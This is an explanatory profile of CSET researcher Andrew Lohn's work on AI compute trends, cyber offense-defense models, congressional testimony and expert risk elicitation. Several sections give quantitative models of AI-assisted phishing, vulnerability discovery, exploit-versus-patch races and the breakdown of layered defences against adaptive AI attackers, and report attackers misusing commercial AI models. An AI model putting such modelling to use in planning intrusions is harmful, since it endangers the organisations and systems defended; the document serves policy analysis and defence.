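CSET then surveyed AI researchers about what was holding them back. The survey ran in June and July 2022, according to CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, and more than 400 researchers answered. Lohn co-wrote the resulting report, *The Main Resource is the Human*, with four others. CSET found that more respondents named talent than compute as important to a project's success, as a priority for extra money, and as a limit on which projects they pursued. Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers. The heaviest users of compute, who are the most likely to build record-breaking models, were more worried about getting enough of it. The survey is therefore good evidence about the field as a whole but weaker evidence about its frontier.

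Lohn wrote about frontier AI again in *Scaling AI* (2023), which he finished before joining the NSC staff. He disclosed that while preparing it he was also paid to red-team Meta's and OpenAI's language models.

He used OpenAI's published results on a programming benchmark to estimate how many problems a model would solve at different training costs, assuming that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train. A $10 million model would solve about 64% of the problems, a $100 million model about 74%, a $1 billion model about 80% and a $1 trillion model about 91%. People who had found cleverer ways to use GPT-4 had already reached 94.4%. The comparison is slightly inexact because the 94.4% was for the full benchmark, while his estimates were based on 23 of its easier problems.

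Larger models also cost more to run. Lohn derived a rule of thumb, in dollars per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one):

running cost ≈ 0.0000235 × √(training cost)

So a model that costs 100 times as much to train costs about ten times as much to run. He thought this would push companies and users towards smaller models. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the smallest version of Meta's LLaMa had 25 times as many downloads as the largest. But the site did not offer the most capable commercial models, so its download counts left out people who needed those.

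He also found that a line with a bend fitted the growth of record training runs far better than a straight one, which suggested that the slowdown was real.

### The forecast against later data

The prediction about compute was right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Over four years that is a 625-fold increase, compared with 18,000-fold on the old trend. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, or 5.8 million petaFLOPS-days. The old trend would have reached that size around September 2022. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, when a run on the old trend would have been about a thousand times larger.

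This prediction was fairly safe, since spending the whole of US GDP on a model was implausible. Lohn and Musser made a riskier guess about GPT-4, imagining a model with 17.5 trillion parameters that would need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days of compute. Lohn's later estimate in *Scaling AI* works out at between 165,000 and 470,000 petaFLOPS-days, so the compute figure was about right, but he put the model's size at only a few hundred billion parameters. Between the two estimates, Google had shown with its Chinchilla model that a smaller model trained on more data could do better than a larger one.

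Lohn was less accurate about spending. In 2023 he wrote that companies seemed more reluctant to increase it. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Those figures cover all of the company's computing, not a single model. Still, *AI and Compute* had treated the $13.25 billion cost of the Higgs search as an improbable sum for a single model in the near term, and one company now spends that much on computing in about four months. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI across the industry at close to $1 trillion a year, roughly twice the Apollo figure.

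AI progress did not slow when compute growth did. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models that month. These models work through a problem step by step before answering, and are the kind of new method that Lohn and Musser said progress would need. Efficiency has also helped. Epoch AI calculated that in one recent year the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while the underlying computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

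But general-purpose models did not give way to specialised ones, and computing power did not become secondary. Growth of five times a year is slow only compared with 11.5 times, and Epoch AI still describes AI progress as "dominated by scale". The advice to favour talent over outspending rivals on compute therefore looks weaker than the forecast that led to it.

The limits that Lohn and Musser identified may still matter. Epoch AI expects current trends to continue through 2030, but its researchers have also described how those trends could slow sooner. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach their useful maximum of about nine months around 2027. Larger projects also take longer to build. A company can buy up to $1 billion of chips in about six months, but Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costing $10 billion to $30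 billion takes two to three years.

### Three models of hacking with AI

People who argued about whether AI would favour attackers or defenders rarely gave numbers. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) built three simple models so that others could see and dispute their assumptions.

The first concerns phishing, in which an attacker sends messages that trick people into opening the way to a network. More messages mean a better chance that someone clicks, but also a better chance that someone raises the alarm. Let c be the chance that a recipient falls for a message, h the chance that a person reports it, m the chance that software catches it, and N the number sent. Then

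chance of an undetected intrusion = [1 − (1 − c)ᴺ] × [(1 − h)(1 − m)]ᴺ

| Scenario | c | h | m | Best number of messages | Chance of undetected intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 3% | 1.5% | 1% | 26 | 28% |
| AI writes as well as a human who tailors each message | 30% | 0.5% | 1% | 9 | 84% |
| The same AI against much better detection software | 30% | 0.5% | 25% | 2 | 28% |

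Despite the jump to 84%, Lohn and Jackson thought that people might be overestimating the effect of AI on phishing, because the attacker needs only nine good messages and a person can write that many. Automation therefore adds less risk for an organisation that already attracts tailored attacks than for a small one that was never worth the effort. The model assumes that each message is independent of the others and that one report exposes the whole campaign. If defenders cannot trace the other messages, the attacker's chances are better than the table shows.

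The second model covers the discovery of vulnerabilities. The number found per week falls over time as

R = C × t^(−α)

where t is the number of weeks, C is the initial rate and α shows how quickly the search dries up. If α is above 1, the total levels off. If it is below 1, the search never runs out, at least on paper. Simple automated testing, which feeds random variations of input to a program until it crashes, starts fast but has an α of 2 to 4. People hunting for rewards start at about six a week with an α of about 0.4, so by the formula they still find about 1.2 a week after a year. An AI with the same start but a tenth of the α would still find about five.

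Whether this helps defenders depends on when the search happens. A fast tool lets a company fix the easy flaws before it releases a product. A more inventive tool keeps finding flaws in software already in use, and defenders have to patch every one, while an attacker needs only one that somebody has failed to patch. Lohn and Jackson therefore thought that inventiveness could do more harm than speed. Real software has a finite number of flaws, but they saw no sign that human searchers were close to finding them all.

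In the third model, attackers write exploits, the code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, while defenders write and install patches:

share of systems exposed = share of vulnerabilities with an exploit × share of systems still unpatched

The model covers the 22% of vulnerabilities that become public before a patch exists. The fitted curve implies that half of these get a patch within about ten days, but half of systems still have not installed an available patch after 100 days. By day 55, about 52% of vulnerabilities have an exploit and about 78% of systems are unpatched, which puts exposure at its peak of 41%. It falls to 8.5% after a year.

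Writing exploits instantly would expose many more systems, but writing patches faster would make little difference because writing them was never the main delay. If AI did both instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than today, according to CSET's *Cyber Swords or Shields?*, a one-page summary of the work. Lohn and Jackson concluded that the best investment for defenders was faster installation of patches, though some machines can't go offline for updates and many organisations fear that an update will break something.

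### Testimony to Congress

Lohn testified three times in 2022. On 3 May he spoke to the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity about AI in cyber operations. He noted in *Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace* (2022) that the hackers who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 had selected parts of the grid by hand, but that a year later their malware could make some of those decisions itself. His main message was that the military should expect attacks on its AI as soon as it proved useful in battle. CSET summarised his advice as an opportunity for the Pentagon to "step ahead of industry in the adversarial context".

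Later that month he appeared before two subcommittees of the House Science, Space and Technology Committee, one on investigations and oversight and the other on research and technology. The hearing, which CSET lists as "Securing the Digital Commons", dealt with open-source software, the subject of much of *Poison in the Well*.

On 22 June he told the House Homeland Security subcommittee on cybersecurity that AI-written text deserved as much concern as fake video. In *Securing the Future* (2022) he described an experiment from CSET's 2021 report *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, in which volunteers read five short messages written by an AI system. Just over half of a group that read nothing favoured sanctions on China. Almost half of those who read messages against sanctions opposed them, twice the share in the group that read nothing. Lohn acknowledged that nobody knew how long the effect would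 last. He recommended giving researchers wider access to AI tools, perhaps through a national research resource, and monitoring which countries were acquiring the tools and why. He also called for media literacy and support for trustworthy sources, but warned that efforts to fight disinformation should not lead people to distrust all information.

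## The National Security Council staff and the return to CSET

CSET lent Lohn to the NSC staff, where he worked in 2023 and 2024. CSET's biography lists him as "the Director for Emerging Technology", which suggests he was the only one, but the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission calls him "a Director", so there may have been others. NSC directors are working-level officials who each handle a set of subjects, draft papers and bring agencies together to work out policy. They normally answer to a senior director, who runs an office under the national security adviser.

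CSET describes the loan as an "Interdepartmental Personnel Act agreement", presumably meaning the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and some nonprofit organisations. The agency and the lender negotiate who pays, and either can cover the whole cost. Assignments can last up to two years, and the agency can extend them by up to two more. CSET doesn't give the terms of Lohn's loan, so it is unclear whether Georgetown or the government paid his salary.

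The White House produced three main AI documents in those years:

- In July 2023 it announced voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, which promised to test their models before release and protect them from theft.
- In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests and security. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
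- In October 2024 Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, which told agencies to adopt AI more quickly and to help protect American developers from foreign spies.

Neither CSET nor the Commission credits Lohn with work on any of them. He mentioned his White House work twice at a hearing in April 2026 (transcript in U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Taking a Bigger Byte*, 2026). He recalled efforts to persuade other countries to tear out Chinese telecommunications equipment, and said the AI models each side could offer were part of the bargaining. He also said that he and his colleagues had "tried a little bit" to make companies with highly capable AI meet cybersecurity standards, but that it was perhaps too early.

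More detail may emerge in the 2030s. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can request Biden White House records from 20 January 2030, five years after the administration ended. Biden could keep some categories, including confidential advice and classified material, closed until January 2037, and classified papers can stay secret for longer.

### Return to research

After working at the White House, Lohn was a visiting scientist at MIT FutureTech, a group that studies what drives progress in computing and how it affects the economy. He worked on the economic and technical requirements of AI, the subject of *AI and Compute*. The Commission says only that the visit was recent.

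Lohn was leading the CyberAI Project by April 2026, but CSET does not say when he took over. The project works on cyber attack and defence. It also tries to anticipate how AI will develop by tracking its financing, chips and algorithms, and the progress of open models (which anyone can download) and closed ones. CSET's *CyberAI* page lists seven researchers, with Lohn first.

### Will AI help attackers or defenders?

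In 2022 Lohn and Jackson modelled three narrow parts of this question: phishing, the search for vulnerabilities, and the race between exploits and patches. In April 2025 Lohn tried to address the whole question.

The idea of an offense-defense balance comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that countries have more reason to attack when technology favours attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) explains that the balance is hard even to define in cyber conflict. It could mean what each side spends, how much damage attacks do, or how far a country can get its way by threatening to attack. Spending alone is a poor guide, since estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differ by a factor of a million. Lohn therefore left open which side is ahead and asked which way AI would shift the balance.

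He collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. To these he added 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict, which Jervis had compiled with Jason Healey and Divyam Nandrajog. He then considered how each would change at four levels of AI ability:

1. AI remains a helpful but error-prone assistant.
2. It becomes reliable enough to work without supervision.
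3. It matches the best human experts.
4. It surpasses them and meets only hard limits, such as the bandwidth of a network or a mathematical proof that a program is secure.

Many of the arguments turned out to support opposing conclusions. For example, hackers inside a network need instructions from outside, and that traffic can give them away. An AI agent that made its own decisions would need fewer instructions, but it would have to run on whatever computing power it could find on the victim's machines, while the defender could run a larger model on its own servers. A government could also ask an AI system how a rival would respond to a cyberattack. That might prevent a miscalculation, or it might encourage the government to go as far as it could without provoking retaliation.

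Lohn listed 44 ways AI might affect cyber conflict but did not reach a single answer. He called the assessments "preliminary and uncertain" and thought each argument deserved its own report. The list is a useful overview of the question, but it came from structured brainstorming and he did not weigh the items against each other, so it gives little idea of which effects will be large.

A month later he wrote a shorter report for policymakers, *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), which was more specific about what could favor attackers or defenders. He thought AI would probably make computer systems harder to attack, as long as it did not find new vulnerabilities faster than defenders could deal with them.

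His main argument was that defenders need reliability more than attackers do. Defenders have a huge number of fairly easy tasks, such as changing settings, checking alerts and updating old code, and a mistake can do as much damage as an attack. Attackers can tolerate more mistakes but need new ideas. AI developers win attention and funding for showing that a model can do something new, which suits attackers. Lohn wanted funders, benchmark designers and journalists to give more credit to models that do simple work without errors.

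His nine recommendations included funding software with mathematical proofs of security, which even a very capable AI cannot break directly, although it might attack the underlying hardware. He also recommended developing ways to patch systems without switching them off, keeping manual controls and staff who know how to use them, and rehearsing for an AI system suddenly finding many new flaws. He warned against giving one AI system all of an organisation's secrets, because a thief could then get them all by stealing that system.

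Others saw more danger from attackers. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that AI had so far helped defenders but that future models might shift the advantage to attackers (CNAS, 2025).

### Attackers who learn

With a grant from the British government's science and technology department, Lohn (2025) worked out in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* what would happen if attackers used AI to automate cyberattacks on a large scale. Organisations usually combine passwords, firewalls, malware scanners and restricted permissions, an approach called defence in depth. Ordinary automated attacks scale badly against it because a thousand copies of the same program all fail at the same barrier, but AI could make every attempt different.

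Suppose first that the attempts are independent. Let n be the number of defences, p the chance that any one of them fails, and N the number of attempts. Then

chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

If ten weak defences each fail 43% of the time, the chance that any of five attackers gets past all ten is about one in a thousand. By the same formula, 25 such defences would do as well against a million attackers, because each extra defence multiplies every attacker's chance of success by 0.43, while each extra attacker adds only one more try.

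Lohn then made the attackers smarter. Once they have beaten a defence, it stays beaten, so they need to get past each one only once. On average this takes

k = n(1 − p) / p attempts

The defender's hope is to notice them first. If each attempt has a chance d of detection and there are A attackers, then

chance of at least one breach = 1 − [1 − (1 − d)ᵏ]ᴬ

In his example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences. Each defence fails about one time in 20, and the defender detects 5% of attempts. An attacker needs about 285 attempts to get through all the defences, and has less than a one in two million chance of going undetected throughout. Across 100,000 attackers, the chance of a breach is a little over 4%. Doubling the number of defences, the difficulty of each one or the detection rate cuts that chance to roughly one in 100 million, while doubling the number of attackers only raises it to about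 9%.

The model is just as sensitive in the other direction. Under its formula, a breach becomes practically certain if detection falls from 5% to 2.5%, or if AI helps attackers beat each defence in about ten tries instead of 20. The model therefore gives good grounds for thinking that defenders can cope with more attackers, but much weaker grounds for thinking they can cope with more capable ones.

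It also assumes that the defences are independent, that attackers do not share what they learn, and that a defender who catches one attacker repairs everything that attacker broke. Lohn left out the possibility that repairs made after one attack also stop others, which would help defenders. But assuming independent defences may be too generous to defenders. He had warned in his paper on cyber conflict that a few AI systems might end up writing or defending most software, in which case one flaw could defeat several defences at once.

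Lohn's public comments on layered defence soon became more pessimistic. In late 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used its models to attack real targets. Lohn responded with an article in *The National Interest* about the breakdown of defence in depth against attackers who adapt and work at large scale. CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises the article. In April 2026 he told the Commission that the strategy "breaks down" against an AI that keeps probing for holes, and cited his own model in support. The model shows how that could happen, but in 2025 he had concluded that layered defences had some chance of holding.

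### Testimony on China, April 2026

The Commission advises Congress on the security effects of economic ties with China. Lohn appeared before it on 30 April 2026, three weeks after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Mythos had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) argued that the United States and China have different goals in AI. In his account, American companies want to build the most capable AI at any cost, hoping to replace much of the workforce and create systems that improve themselves. China wants its AI to be widely used, and its companies give away models that are cheaper to develop and good enough for many purposes. This takes customers from American firms and reduces American influence. Even large US companies use Chinese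 models, because they can run them on their own servers and keep their data private.

Lohn argued that China does not simply want the best American technology, noting that it blocks American AI services and had not bought any of the chips Washington had recently allowed it to buy. But Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips, and the leading American developers had accused China of training copies on their models' output, a technique called distillation. He described China's motives as mixed. Smuggling on that scale suggests that at least some Chinese companies care about having the most advanced AI as well as about reach.

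On hacking, Lohn returned to a conclusion from his 2022 work with Jackson that writing patches is easier than getting them installed. Once a patch is released, an attacker can study it to find the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. AI makes this faster, so an American lead in finding flaws could give China ways to break in. Lohn suggested that people who report flaws should do more of the patch writing and testing. He also thought the usual 90 days' notice before a flaw is published should account for how many reports a company receives at once.

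He said that attackers were mostly experimenting so far, while software maintainers were "starting to be overwhelmed from too much help". Some had stopped paying rewards for bug reports because they could not keep up. But most major intrusions had exploited basic lapses such as default passwords, and AI could help find and fix those. He concluded that it was "not clear yet who benefits".

His broadest recommendation was that before giving AI companies energy, water, financial backing or relief from regulation, Congress should demand assurances that they could protect their technology from theft.

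### Questions from the commissioners

Commissioner Reva Price asked whether the government was relying on AI companies to police themselves. Lohn said it was and should stop. He proposed mandatory cybersecurity standards for companies with high enough model training costs or revenue, because they could afford to comply.

When Commissioner Leland Miller asked what Congress should do about distillation, Lohn was less sure. He had listed three federal laws that might forbid it in his written testimony, and he suggested asking the companies whether they could stop it. He and his colleague Kyle Miller had made some rough calculations the day before, and stopping distillation had looked "less impossible than I anticipated, but very challenging". It is hard to stop because it looks much like ordinary use and does not need many accounts. That is a problem for his main recommendation, since a company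 that sells access to its models may be unable to promise that nobody will copy them. He also said that nobody knew how much of China's progress was due to copying.

Joseph Lin, who runs a cyber company called Twenty, told the Commission that weak American responses had emboldened China to plant malware in power and water systems. Lohn mostly agreed but thought China still respected some limits, because cutting off American power could bring a military response. When Randall Schriver, the Commission's chair, asked whether those limits would hold in a war, Lohn said they would be weaker once missiles were flying. He did not think the United States could deter such attacks by cyber means alone, and he blamed the failure of deterrence on the country having tolerated earlier Russian intrusions into its power grids. He was more hopeful about disrupting China's hackers for a week in a crisis than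 about keeping them out permanently.

### Later statements on cyber policy

In July 2026 Lohn and Jessica Ji, a CSET analyst, argued that blocking access to the most capable models was not a sustainable answer to AI-enabled attacks, and called for a long-term national strategy led by the federal government and supported by AI companies, according to CSET's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026). In April he had supported Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders early access to its cybersecurity model. That is consistent with the July argument if early access is a way to give defenders time to prepare.

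His refusal to name a winner still looks reasonable. In *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that AI was both magnifying attacks and strengthening defences. But the report also describes attackers who had moved beyond experiments. In February, a low-skilled attacker used commercial AI services in a widespread campaign to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. Lohn hoped AI would help defenders fix basic lapses like these.

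### How to ask experts about catastrophe

In May 2026 Lohn published *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. Researchers often ask experts for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. In one study, a group worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25%, while a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Lohn argued that a single probability hides part of what the experts disagree about.

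He used a die as an example. You have seen three of its six sides, and one has a star while two are blank. Judging by those three, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But you have firm evidence of only one star in six sides, so your "Belief" in a star is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the "Plausibility" of a star is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is your ignorance. These terms come from Dempster-Shafer theory, an established branch of mathematics.

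For AI, an expert would divide 100% among three things: evidence that a catastrophe will happen (C), evidence that it won't (N), and ignorance. Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N

probability = C / (C + N)

Lohn showed that the two groups could in principle have identical evidence for catastrophe. Suppose both set C at 0.05%. The sceptics could reach their 0.1% by setting N at 49.95%, and the worried group could reach its 25% by setting N at 0.15% and attributing almost everything else to ignorance. They would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe and how much they did not know. But interviews with the real groups suggest that they disagreed about the evidence too. The worried group was impressed that more intelligent species had driven others to extinction, while the sceptics thought that large changes usually come slowly.

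Ignorance also matters when someone combines the views of several experts. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, the combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is confidence that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives about 4% for both Belief and Plausibility, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

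Lohn acknowledged that this dependence on the choice of rule was an important shortcoming. The numbers would still be guesses, and could be worse than ordinary probabilities, which forecasters have more practice making. But his practical advice does not depend on the mathematics. He suggested that policymakers continue to ask experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.
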